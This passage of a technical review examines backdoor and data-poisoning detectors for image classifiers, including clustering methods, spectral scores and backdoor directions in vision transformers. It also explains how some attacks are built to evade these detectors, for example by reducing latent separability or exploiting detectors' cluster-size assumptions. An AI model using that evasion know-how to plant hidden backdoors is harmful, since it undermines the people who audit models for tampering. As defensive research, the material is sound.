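| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 100% |

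At a poisoning ratio of 9.6%, Activation Clustering found 39.5% of the poisoned samples and CCA-UD found 99.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because CCA-UD also flagged 5% of the clean samples in the target class and Activation Clustering flagged none. But Activation Clustering also had a much lower AUC, 0.757 compared with 0.999 for CCA-UD.

Activation Clustering fails at both the lowest and highest poisoning ratios in the table, for different reasons. At low ratios, the clustering step itself fails. K-means with k = 2 searches for the two centres that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centre, and it can reduce that total either by isolating the poisoned group or by splitting the large clean group in half.

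A rough calculation shows when each split wins. Suppose that a class has n samples, that a share ε of them is poisoned, and that the two group means lie a distance D apart. Suppose also that both groups are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of σ along their widest direction, and that this direction is at right angles to the gap. Isolating the poison reduces the total by nε(1 − ε)D². Cutting the whole class in half across its widest direction reduces it by (2/π)nσ². Isolating the poison is therefore the better split only if

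D > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

The gap required for k-means to separate the poisoned group grows as the group shrinks, from 2.7σ at a ratio of 9.6% to 5.1σ at 2.5% and 8σ at 1%.

Activation Clustering probably found either nearly all the poison in a target class or almost none of it. The rates of 9.9%, 39.5% and 79.2% in the table are averages over ten target classes, and they are about what would result if it had found all the poison in one, four and eight classes respectively, and none in the rest.

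At 35.9%, Activation Clustering separates the groups well (AUC 0.998), but its poisoned-cluster test fails because the poisoned cluster is larger than the threshold allows. At 55%, the poisoned cluster is the larger of the two, and the AUC of 0.001 means that the method separates the groups almost perfectly but swaps their labels. SCAn has the same error at 55%, flagging every clean sample in the target class.

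Beatrix and CCA-UD do not use cluster size to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, and both still work at 55%. Cluster Impurity, a 2019 method in Guo and colleagues' comparison, does not rely on cluster size either. It blurs the images in each cluster with an averaging filter and checks whether the network's predicted labels change, which assumes that blurring removes the trigger. With the 3×3 patch, its AUC at 55% was 0.953. With the brightness ramp, which blurring does not remove, its average AUC was only 0.178.

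CCA-UD's detection rates are lowest at the smallest poisoning ratios, at 90.8% for the patch with a ratio of 2.5% and 87.1% for the ramp with a ratio of 3.5%. Even 2.5% is about 150 poisoned images in a digit class of 6,000, well above the 20 that DBSCAN needs to form a cluster. Guo and colleagues did not test lower ratios, so there is no baseline for CCA-UD at 1%, the ratio that results from poisoning 0.1% of a ten-class dataset.

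The limits of Activation Clustering also vary by task. In the clean-label attack on clothes, its AUC rose from 0.513 at a ratio of 9.6% to 0.940 at 13.4%, and was 1.000 from 18.6% to 45%. On traffic signs, the AUC was 0.793 at 5% and 0.869 at 55%, where one would expect a collapse based on the digit results. Guo and colleagues do not explain this exception. Their 39.5% on digits also contrasts with the near-perfect clusters that Chen and colleagues found with 10% of each digit class poisoned. The two teams used different networks and triggers, so the gap D probably differed too.

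The type of trigger also matters. With a CIFAR-10 trigger that works only on images from one source class, Activation Clustering and Beatrix both had an AUC of about 0.75 at ratios up to 13.4%. At 18.6% and above, all the detectors worked very well.

### Two detectors that fail together

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tests whether combining two detectors works better than using either alone. The method converts each sample's spectral score into a percentile rank ŝ, from 0 to 1, within its class. It then splits the class with k-means and sets a flag f to 1 for samples in the smaller cluster if that cluster holds no more than 35% of the class. This limit guards against false alarms in clean classes. The fused score is ½ŝ + ½f.

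Tamang used 4,708 small chest X-rays in two classes from PneumoniaMNIST, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The attack added a white 3×3 square to an image and changed its label. Tamang trained a small residual network classifier on each dataset at poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with five random seeds per rate, for 40 runs in total. The table gives averages over the five seeds, with class shares from the formula above.

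| Dataset | Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of class | Attack success rate | Spectral AUC | Poison found by clustering | Fused AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
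| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last row, the backdoor works almost every time, and neither detector finds it. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. The guard probably caused this, because half of the target class was poisoned and its limit was 35%. Tamang did not inspect the clusters that the guard suppressed, so they may have separated the poison well, as they did at 35.9% in the digit experiment. Because every flag is zero, the fused score is half the spectral rank and cannot improve on it.

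Tamang does not explain why the spectral scores fail, but their formula suggests a reason. The scores measure distance from the class mean, and when half of the class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned means are equally far from it. Both groups then receive similar scores, however far apart they are. The runs do not test this explanation directly, but it fits the fall in AUC on CIFAR-10 as the ratio approaches one half.

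The percentile ranks also lower the spectral AUC. Every class has its own top ranks, so some clean images from other classes outrank some of the poisoned ones. Even if the poisoned samples filled exactly the top ranks of their class, the AUC on the X-rays could not exceed 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates. The measured values almost equal these limits, so on this dataset the spectral scores ranked the poisoned samples nearly perfectly within their class, and most of the gain from fusion makes up for the AUC lost through the percentile ranking.

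A stricter rule flags a sample only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, clustering alone found all of them with no false alarms, but the stricter rule found only 145. It could not have found more, because the class had 1,449 images.

In five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, clustering flagged 1,731 images (3.5% of the dataset) in one run, 1,499 (3.0%) in another, and none in the other three. Tamang has no explanation for the difference. A fair comparison between architectures therefore needs several training runs of each.

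This study has a single author and tests one small network, one trigger and images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, but it shows that k-means can work even when the poisoning ratio is small. Clustering found 99.6% of the poisoned images at a ratio of 3.7% on the X-rays, while Activation Clustering found at most a tenth of them at ratios of 2.5% and 5% on digits. A baseline measured on one dataset and network does not necessarily hold for another.

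### When poisoned and clean vectors overlap

A favourable ratio does not help if the poisoned vectors lie among the clean ones. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the feature vectors, and the network's weights and channels. It covers four image datasets and three architectures, and its main comparison uses the convolutional network ResNet18.

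One of their measures is the silhouette score between clean and poisoned samples, where a value near 0 means the two groups overlap. They computed it after compressing the feature vectors with t-SNE, a non-linear projection similar to UMAP. The table shows some of their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisoned share of dataset | Attack success rate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
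| BadNets (visible patch) | 5% | 100% | 0.507 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 0.355 |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 5% | 99.8% | 0.500 |
| Narcissus (clean label) | 5% | 100% | 0.491 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 |
| Adap-Patch (designed to reduce separation) | 5% | 30.1% | 0.254 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 |

The BadNets attack at a 0.3% poisoning rate poisoned only 2.9% of its target class and still succeeded every time. Backdoors therefore work at ratios where Activation Clustering found almost nothing in the digit experiment.

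A hard-to-see trigger does not necessarily produce overlap. BppAttack changes the images very little, but its silhouette score is almost the same as the visible patch's. Across 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, the average within-dataset rank correlation between the image measures and the feature measures was −0.09, so a trigger's visibility barely predicts whether clustering will find it.

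Attacks can also be designed to weaken latent separability. However, a low silhouette score alone does not show that a backdoor is well hidden, because a backdoor that the network has not learned also leaves no separate group. Adap-Patch at 5% succeeded on only 30.1% of triggered images, so its score of 0.254 is weak evidence of a well-hidden backdoor. The low scores of Adap-Patch and Narcissus at 0.3% are stronger evidence because both attacks worked.

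Even there, some trace of the trigger remains. A second measure compares the distributions of clean and triggered test images along the directions that best distinguish them. It gave 1.90 for Narcissus at 0.3%, not far below the 2.01 for BadNets at 5%. Calculating it requires triggered images, which a defender does not have. The vectors can differ along some direction without forming groups that an unsupervised method could find. For Narcissus and Adap-Patch, the triggers are also stronger in the test images than in the training data, which makes the two measures harder to compare.

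Poisoned samples can also form several groups. Tajalli and colleagues found that images poisoned by WaNet, which warps the whole image, split according to their original class. The split lowers the silhouette score, which treats all the poison as one group, and conflicts with Activation Clustering's assumption of two clusters. Their alternative measure compares each subgroup separately with the clean target class. CCA-UD can in principle handle the split.

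The study included a small vision transformer, ViT-Small, and its results illustrate why architectures need to be compared under similar conditions. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's silhouette score fell from 0.382 on ResNet18 to 0.195 on the transformer, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 98.5% to 22.1%, so the lower score may only reflect a failed attack. BadNets succeeded every time on both networks, and its score fell from 0.507 to 0.263. This is better evidence of a difference between architectures, although the transformer was also less accurate on clean images (about 81%, compared with 94.5%). Narcissus also succeeded every time on both networks, and its score hardly changed, from 0.491 to 0.467.

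Some triggers work on models trained without any poisoned samples. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models trained on clean data for patterns that act like a backdoor trigger, and found 315 of these natural backdoors. One convolutional network assigned 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class when a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels was added to each 224 by 224 image. The researchers trace natural backdoors mainly to features that models learn from the dataset.

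Since there was no poisoned training set to inspect, Tao and colleagues applied Activation Clustering to inputs carrying the natural triggers, and it did not detect them. Another input detector, STRIP, also failed on most of the models. The researchers attribute STRIP's failure to natural triggers using features the model has learned from ordinary images, whereas a planted trigger adds its own feature. The same reasoning probably applies to Activation Clustering, so a natural backdoor in a transformer would be a poor test of whether clustering transfers.

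### The narrow range of existing tests

Most published tests do not vary these conditions enough to provide a baseline for other architectures. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences in their review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they write that these defences were tested only on those two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three. About 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers test one to three types of model, usually from the ResNet family. The two most common attacks are BadNets and an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, both from 2017.

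The review also includes new experiments with 15 defences, including Spectral Signatures, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100 with Spectral Signatures applied, attacks still succeeded on average 41%, 64%, 80% and 95% of the time when 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the dataset was poisoned. These averages cover several attacks and all four architectures.

For the mislabelling attacks, these rates correspond to about 33%, 50%, 83% and 95% of the target class. Spectral Signatures treats the poisoned samples as outliers of their class, but at the two highest rates they are the majority. On ImageNet-1K, they make up about 83% of the class even at the lowest rate. Poor results under these conditions are weak evidence about the architecture. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times with the same convolutional network and attack, the attack success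 rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

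## Where a vision transformer represents a trigger

In a convolutional classifier, the pooled or flattened activations before the output are the obvious feature vector for a clustering detector. A vision transformer keeps a separate vector for every token in every layer, so the defender has to choose which ones to cluster. A poor choice can make the detector miss a trigger that the network has learned well.

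### Tokens and the residual stream

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers, called blocks, and represents each token by 768 numbers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 196 patch tokens and one [CLS] token. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, give equations for one block. Let X be the table of all token vectors, with one row per token. The block computes

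X′ = X + Attention(LayerNorm(X))

X″ = X′ + MLP(LayerNorm(X′))

and passes X″ to the next block. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

Both steps add to the existing vectors instead of replacing them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If a trigger shifts one token's vector, the shift stays in the stream unless a later step adds something that cancels it.

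Attention uses a learned matrix to compute a vector from every token, then gives each token a weighted sum of these vectors. It computes a separate set of weights for each token, and each set adds up to 1. Every block of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads that do this in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and can give weight to different patches.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. This gives every token the same length, √768 or about 27.7. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant.

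After the last block, the model normalises the [CLS] vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per class to get the class scores. The output layer receives nothing else from the image, so a working backdoor must change the final [CLS] vector. This applies even to TrojViT, which places the backdoor in the output layer. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojViT's poisoned vectors as indistinguishable from clean ones. They cannot be identical, because identical vectors would receive identical scores, but a detector that does not examine the output layer may miss the difference. In any case, TrojViT leaves no poisoned training samples to cluster, because it alters the model's weights.

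The argument covers only the last layer. It also does not say whether the change is large compared with the differences among clean images.

### The cost of each choice

A defender has to choose a layer and then decide whether to cluster the [CLS] vector, the mean of the patch tokens, or all the tokens joined into one long vector. The table illustrates the choice for ViT-B/16 with calculated rather than measured values. It assumes that a small sticker has shifted one patch token by a distance of 1 in an early layer, before attention has spread the effect to other tokens.

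| Vector to cluster | Number of entries | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] token | 768 | 0 until attention carries it over |
| Mean of the patch tokens | 768 | 1/196, or about 0.005 |
| All 197 tokens joined | 151,296 | 1 |

Averaging shrinks the shift 196-fold, but it also reduces the variation among clean images. If the tokens varied independently, that variation would shrink 14-fold (the square root of 196), so the shift would become 14 times smaller relative to it. Patches of the same image resemble each other, so the actual factor lies somewhere between 14 and 196. The shift shrinks less when the trigger covers more patches. For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels turns a 3×3 sticker into a 21×21 one, which touches at least four patches. If four tokens shift by the same vector, averaging shrinks the shift only 49-fold.

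Joining the tokens into one vector preserves the shift but adds the variation of 196 other tokens. Suppose that the trigger moves its token by as much as that token typically differs between two clean images. The squared distance between a clean and a triggered image then has 198 equal parts instead of 197, so the distance is only about 0.25% larger than between two clean images. Compressing the vectors with PCA first may not help, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, and these may not include a shift in one token.

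The length of the joined vector is also a problem. The vector has 151,296 entries, more than 16 times the 9,216 at which SCAn ran for over a week and Beatrix did little better than chance. SCAn's covariance matrix would have 22.9 billion entries and take up about 92 gigabytes at four bytes each. A defender with 5,000 clean images, as in SCAn's main experiments on CIFAR-10, could not invert that matrix without a further correction, because 5,000 vectors cannot vary in 151,296 independent directions.

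The [CLS] vector has neither problem, but it contains no information about the trigger until attention moves some into it. Models such as Swin have no [CLS] token and classify an image from the mean of its final tokens. For these models, the last-layer mean is the natural choice because a working backdoor must change it.

### How attention amplifies a small patch

Attention can undo the dilution. If the [CLS] token weighted all 197 tokens equally, the patch with the sticker would get about 0.5% of the weight. A head that puts 60% of its weight on that patch gives it about 118 times as much.

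Huang and colleagues found that triggers change these weights. On clean images, different heads give weight to different regions, though they all concentrate it to a similar degree. With a patch trigger, nearly all heads put their weight on the patch that contains it. They measure this overlap by the average cosine similarity between the heads' weights over the patches, which approaches 1 when all heads give most weight to the same place.

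When the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, some heads spread their attention weight over almost all the patches, while others concentrate it on the few where the pattern is strongest. The researchers measure this with the entropy of each head's weights, −Σ a log a, where a is the weight on one patch. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few patches, and the faint trigger makes it vary more than usual between heads. Measuring the overlap between heads missed this trigger completely. Both signals tend to peak in the deeper layers.

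The three patch attacks in their main tests all use optimised triggers, and BadViT's is optimised specifically to attract attention. An ordinary sticker may attract less. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) gives related evidence for a plain patch. It compares two classifiers that both started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. One was then trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on images poisoned with BadNets. An algorithm described in words what each attention head responds to. Adding the trigger barely changed these descriptions in the clean model but changed them considerably in the backdoored one, mostly in the later layers.

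### A direction for the trigger

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors themselves. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger. For each image in a sample of the clean training data, they made a copy with the trigger, ran both versions through the backdoored model and subtracted the activations at layer l. The average difference is the backdoor direction,

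r^l = (1/N) Σ (x_t^l − x^l),

where x^l and x_t^l are the activations for the clean and the triggered version of one image, and N is the number of pairs. Since both versions show the same object, most of the image's own content cancels out. The team computed one direction from the [CLS] token alone and another from all tokens joined together.

The experiments used ready-made ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. These had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. All the attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images. BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN use a fixed pattern. WaNet warps the image, BPP reduces its colour levels, SSBA adds a faint pattern that depends on the image, and InputAware generates a different trigger for each input. Not every attack was available for every dataset.

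Karayalçin and colleagues used activation steering to test whether the direction controls the backdoor. They added the direction to the activations of clean images at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and counted how many predictions changed to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many were classified correctly again. The table gives averages over the 33 models whose attack success rate was at least 90%.

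| Dataset (models) | Attack success rate | Clean images flipped, [CLS] | Clean images flipped, all tokens | Triggered images corrected, [CLS] | Triggered images corrected, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 22.8% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 19.7% | 39.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (8) | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 21.6% | 51.9% |
| All (33) | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% | 21.3% | 53.8% |

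Adding a single fixed vector to all tokens activates the backdoor almost as reliably as the trigger does. Adding it only to the [CLS] token works less well, and subtracting the vector corrects only about a fifth of the triggered images. The researchers did not tune the strength of the intervention. For each model, they used the layer where the sum of the two success rates rose most from the previous layer.

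Success with all tokens is less informative in the earliest layers, because the model turns patches into tokens with a linear operation. Adding the average difference to those tokens is therefore nearly the same as pasting the trigger onto the image.

A second test removes the direction from the model's weights. The team replaced each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

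where r̂ is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. After this change, none of these matrices can add anything along r̂. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The model labelled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 2.1% before. The one exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

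The appendix complicates this result with figures for precision and recall, apparently for the target class, before and after the change. In the CIFAR-100 model with 5% TrojanNN poisoning, recall fell from 90% to zero, so the model no longer recognised any image of the target class. With WaNet, it fell from 75% to 14%. Such a loss barely changes overall accuracy, because the target class makes up only 1% of the test images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loss with TrojanNN was much smaller, from 92% to 88% at 10% poisoning. In some models, the backdoor direction therefore contains evidence for the target class as well as for the trigger. Clean images of that class share this evidence, so it does not help a detector tell them from poisoned ones.

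### Early and late arrivals

Repeating the steering experiment at each layer shows where the trigger reaches the [CLS] token. In early layers, changing the [CLS] token has almost no effect. The share of flipped images then rises sharply within two or three layers. The layer where this happens depends more on the attack than on the dataset. For SSBA, the rise comes at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets.

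SSBA, WaNet and BPP, which change the whole image slightly, reach the [CLS] token earlier than fixed, visible patterns do. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can use the same feature to detect these small changes in each patch separately. A fixed picture blended over the image looks different in every patch, so the model needs a different detector at each position and has to combine the results.

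Fixed triggers show up earlier in the joined vector. For BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, steering all tokens works best in the earliest layers, when each part of the trigger is still in its own token. For WaNet, BPP and InputAware, steering all tokens in those layers does not reach the full attack success rate. These triggers change the pixels differently in each image, so one average vector cannot reproduce their effect.

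The researchers repeated the test on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, trained on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. For Swin-S, they used the mean of the tokens in place of [CLS]. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the first layers, but steering [CLS] or the mean worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens worked from a few layers in, and steering [CLS] or the mean worked from about the middle of the network. The pattern therefore does not depend on a single design, although the researchers tested only two attacks.

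A detector that clusters [CLS] vectors from a middle layer might detect a warp but miss a sticker. By the last layer, the [CLS] vector contains information about both triggers, but it also contains most of the evidence about the object in the image.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the middle layers represent the trigger. Without using the trigger, the team searched for small changes to clean images that would alter the predicted label, limiting each change to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The CIFAR-100 model with 10% BPP poisoning assigned 1,327 of 3,200 altered images to the target class. At layer 6, the change in these images' [CLS] vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the backdoor direction, compared with 0.23 for the other altered images. The two figures were 0.68 and −0.13 for WaNet. They were 0.05 and 0.06 for BadNets, so the search found no sign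 of the sticker's direction at that layer. The results suggest that a defender could approximate the direction of some distributed triggers without knowing the trigger.

The researchers also built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It tests whether an early layer writes directly into the final score of one class. Let c_i be the row of the output matrix for class i, and W an output matrix of an early layer. Large entries in c_iᵀW mean that whatever the layer adds to the stream already favours class i. The detector adds up all magnitudes above a threshold t over the first few layers, which gives each class a score s_i, and then computes

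Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the scores other than s_top, t).

A class counts as suspicious if Z exceeds 3. The method takes about a minute per model. It identifies WaNet and BPP easily, but SSBA is borderline and it misses patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the layer results, since the triggers it finds are the ones that reach the [CLS] token early. An attacker who controls training could evade the method fairly easily. It identifies a target class but not the poisoned samples, so a defender could at most use it to decide which class to cluster.

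### From a known direction to unknown clusters

The backdoor direction makes latent separability plausible in vision transformers, but it does not show that clustering would find the poisoned samples. Karayalçin and colleagues knew which images were triggered, so they could average the activations from triggered and clean images separately. A clustering detector has to separate the two groups without that knowledge.

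The study compares an image with a copy of itself, whereas a detector compares a poisoned image with clean images of the target class. In the last layers, the trigger has shifted the [CLS] vector of a frog image, for example, towards the vectors of the target class. The direction describes this shift well, but the shift brings the poisoned image closer to the clean images that the detector has to separate it from. The detector can identify the poisoned image only by the part of the shift that clean target images lack.

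A clustering algorithm that relies on distance can miss poisoned examples even when one direction separates them from clean ones. Suppose that poisoned and clean vectors lie 2 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each group, so that a flat boundary halfway between them separates them almost without error. Suppose also that all the vectors vary with a standard deviation of 1 along another direction, perhaps because of the background. If 10% of the class is poisoned, k-means isolates the poison only when the gap exceeds about 2.7 times the standard deviation along the widest direction. Here the gap is only 2 times that standard deviation, so k-means splits the class by background. Dividing the background coordinate by ten would make the poison easy to find.

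Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the general principle behind this example in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. Stretching or rotating the space without merging different points does not change whether a flat boundary can separate two groups, but it can change the distances between points and therefore the clusters. A transformer can therefore contain a usable backdoor direction in a space where k-means or DBSCAN groups the points differently. The low silhouette score that Tajalli and colleagues measured for a fully successful BadNets attack on ViT-Small is consistent with this.

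The BackdoorBench models would also be poorly suited to some clustering detectors. If the poisoned images come from outside the target class, they make up between 50% and 95% of the samples with the target label on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Detectors that treat the smaller group as poisoned would then flag the clean images in most of these cases, even if the transformer separated the two groups perfectly.

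### Outlier tokens

Some variation in a transformer's vectors has little to do with the object or the trigger. Many vision transformers produce a few tokens with far larger values than the rest. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), all tokens in DINO, a transformer trained without labels, have lengths below 100, while its successor DINOv2 produces several above 150. Lu and colleagues counted about two or three of these massive tokens per image. In the middle and later layers, they attract a large share of the attention from all other tokens. When Lu and colleagues removed them, other tokens grew large and took over their role.

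Outlier tokens tend to lie where the image has little detail. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms and found that in the largest DINOv2 model they were about 2.5 times as likely as other tokens to fall in such areas. Earlier work had linked outliers to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. The base-sized DINOv2 had none, so a defender cannot tell from a model's size whether it produces them.

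An example with partly invented numbers shows how much outlier tokens could affect clustering. Suppose ordinary tokens have a length of 50 and outliers a length of 150. One image has its outlier in the sky at the top left, and another has it at the bottom right. The images differ by at least 100 at each of these positions, which adds at least 20,000 to the squared distance between their joined vectors. A trigger that shifts one token by 50 adds only 2,500, so clustering could group images by the position of their plain background. Averaging the 196 tokens has a similar weakness, because one additional outlier shifts the mean by at least 100/196, twice as much as the trigger does.

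Normalising the tokens before clustering removes the differences in length, but the outliers still point in unusual directions. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons, and a defender could edit those neurons' activations to remove the outliers before clustering. High attention is not a reliable sign of an outlier. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that received exceptional attention from the [CLS] token without having unusually long vectors. A detector that discarded every patch that receives high attention might also discard the one with the sticker, which attracts attention for a different reason.

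The [CLS] vector is less exposed to these tokens because it is not one of them, but averaging it with patch tokens would combine numbers with different roles. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of token. The layer normalisation before attention pushes it close to zero, and below zero in DINOv2 and the supervised model DeiT-III, while the similarity among patch tokens stays positive. Distances measured before normalisation can therefore differ from those measured after it. In deeper layers, the two kinds of token also have their largest values in increasingly different entries of the vector.

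These five studies examine ordinary transformer behaviour, not backdoors. They identify sources of variation that could dominate the distances, but they don't show how strong those sources are in a backdoored ViT-B/16.

### CCA-UD's test without a ReLU

To decide whether a cluster is poisoned, CCA-UD adds the cluster's deviation β to clean samples of other classes and counts how many change to the suspect class. The ReLU step in this test relies on Guo and colleagues' assumption that features are never negative.

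The residual stream of a transformer contains positive and negative numbers, so replacing the negative ones with zero would destroy information. GELU, the usual non-linear function in a ViT, sits inside the MLP, and its outputs never fall below about −0.17. A defender could cluster these outputs, but the residual stream carries most of the information past the MLP, so no function f₂ can compute the class from the GELU outputs alone.

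Leaving out the ReLU can change the test's result. In the earlier three-feature network, the score for class 1 is y and the score for class 3 is x + z. Adding a dirty-label cluster's deviation of (−3, 3, 8) to a clean class-1 sample (1, 4, 0) gives (−2, 7, 8). With ReLU, this becomes (0, 7, 8), and class 3 wins by 8 to 7. Without it, class 3 scores −2 + 8 = 6, so class 1 wins and the test misses the poison. The −2 appears because β subtracts class-3 features that the class-1 image hardly has, and ReLU limits the effect of this subtraction.

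For the final [CLS] vector, the problem is more general. The output layer is linear, so the class scores are s(x) = W f₁(x) + b, where W is the output matrix and b a list of constants. Adding β changes them to s(x) + Wβ, and from the definition of β,

Wβ = average scores of the cluster − average scores of the clean samples of the class.

If the network gives poisoned and clean samples the same average scores, Wβ is zero and no labels change, no matter how far apart the two groups are. The test would detect poison only if the network favoured the target class more strongly on poisoned samples than on clean ones. This may often happen, but the separation between the clusters does not guarantee it.

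The defender can avoid this cancellation by working in an earlier layer and using all the remaining blocks as f₂. These blocks contain attention, normalisation and GELU, so they do not just add a constant to every score. Layer normalisation also partly replaces ReLU, because it returns an altered vector to the usual scale before attention or the MLP uses it, although the residual stream still carries the unscaled sum forward. The defender could also limit each entry to the range found in clean samples.

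The test then becomes activation steering with β in place of the known direction r, so the defender again has to choose between the [CLS] token and all tokens. Steering results suggest that using all tokens would suit fixed triggers in early layers, if the defender could find the cluster in 151,296 dimensions. The choice of layer matters more with the [CLS] token. β contains both the trigger and the difference between the poisoned images' original classes and the target class, so it should resemble r most closely in layers where the trigger has reached the [CLS] token but most of the class evidence has not. SSBA, WaNet and BPP may have such layers in the middle of the network. There is probably no such layer for a sticker that reaches the [CLS] token in the last few layers, so the [CLS] test might work better for subtle distortions than for visible patches.

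Computing β by subtracting the average of all classes' clean images instead would not solve the problem, because β would contain the target class's own features. Clean clusters would then flip labels as well.

CCA-UD's low cutoff, 2% of the clean samples on CIFAR-10, helps the defender. Adding the known direction to the [CLS] token alone flipped 59.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average, so even a poor estimate of that direction might exceed the cutoff. But Guo and colleagues showed only for networks with ReLU features that clean clusters stay below such a cutoff, and the steering experiments did not test the deviations of clean clusters.

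## Detectors tested on vision transformers

A clustering detector may miss the poisoned samples even when a vision transformer has a clear backdoor direction, so these detectors need to be tested directly. The most detailed detection results for vision transformers come from methods that use other signals. One counts how often the predicted label changes when patches are removed, another tracks how a single image's features move as patches are removed, and a third compares attention heads. There is less evidence on Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn, Beatrix and CCA-UD, and most of it is indirect.

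### What BackdoorBench measures

Karayalçin and colleagues state that defences which work well on convolutional models perform significantly worse on vision transformers, citing *BackdoorBench* and its online results for CIFAR-100. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, including Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, on four datasets with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. It used three convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19 and ConvNeXt-tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

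The benchmark's metrics do not include true or false positive rates. They describe the model that remains after the whole defence has run, by its accuracy on clean images, its attack success rate, and the share of triggered images that it classifies correctly. A combined score, the defence effectiveness rate, is

DER = (max(0, drop in attack success rate) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

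A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a fully successful backdoor at no cost in accuracy scores 1.

This score can be low even when a detector finds most of the poisoned images. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, and a detector finds 90% of them. The remaining 500 make up about 1.1% of the filtered dataset. BadNets can succeed with less than that, so a network retrained on the filtered data would probably learn the backdoor again. The detector would then score about 0.5, the same as one that found nothing. The benchmark's results on PreAct-ResNet18, a convolutional network, fit this pattern, as the attack success rate after Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that filters miss more poisoned samples when the dataset contains more of them.

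Many of the other defences repair a trained model by pruning neurons or training it further. Three of the pruning methods (ANP, EP and BNP) use information from batch normalisation layers. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation instead, so these methods could fail on it for reasons unrelated to clustering.

The benchmark also uses CIFAR-100, where mislabelled images make up most of the target class at the two highest poisoning rates tested, 5% and 10%. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures would therefore probably fail on a convolutional network too. The benchmark does not show how many poisoned samples the detectors found, though it may well show that defended transformers keep more of their backdoors.

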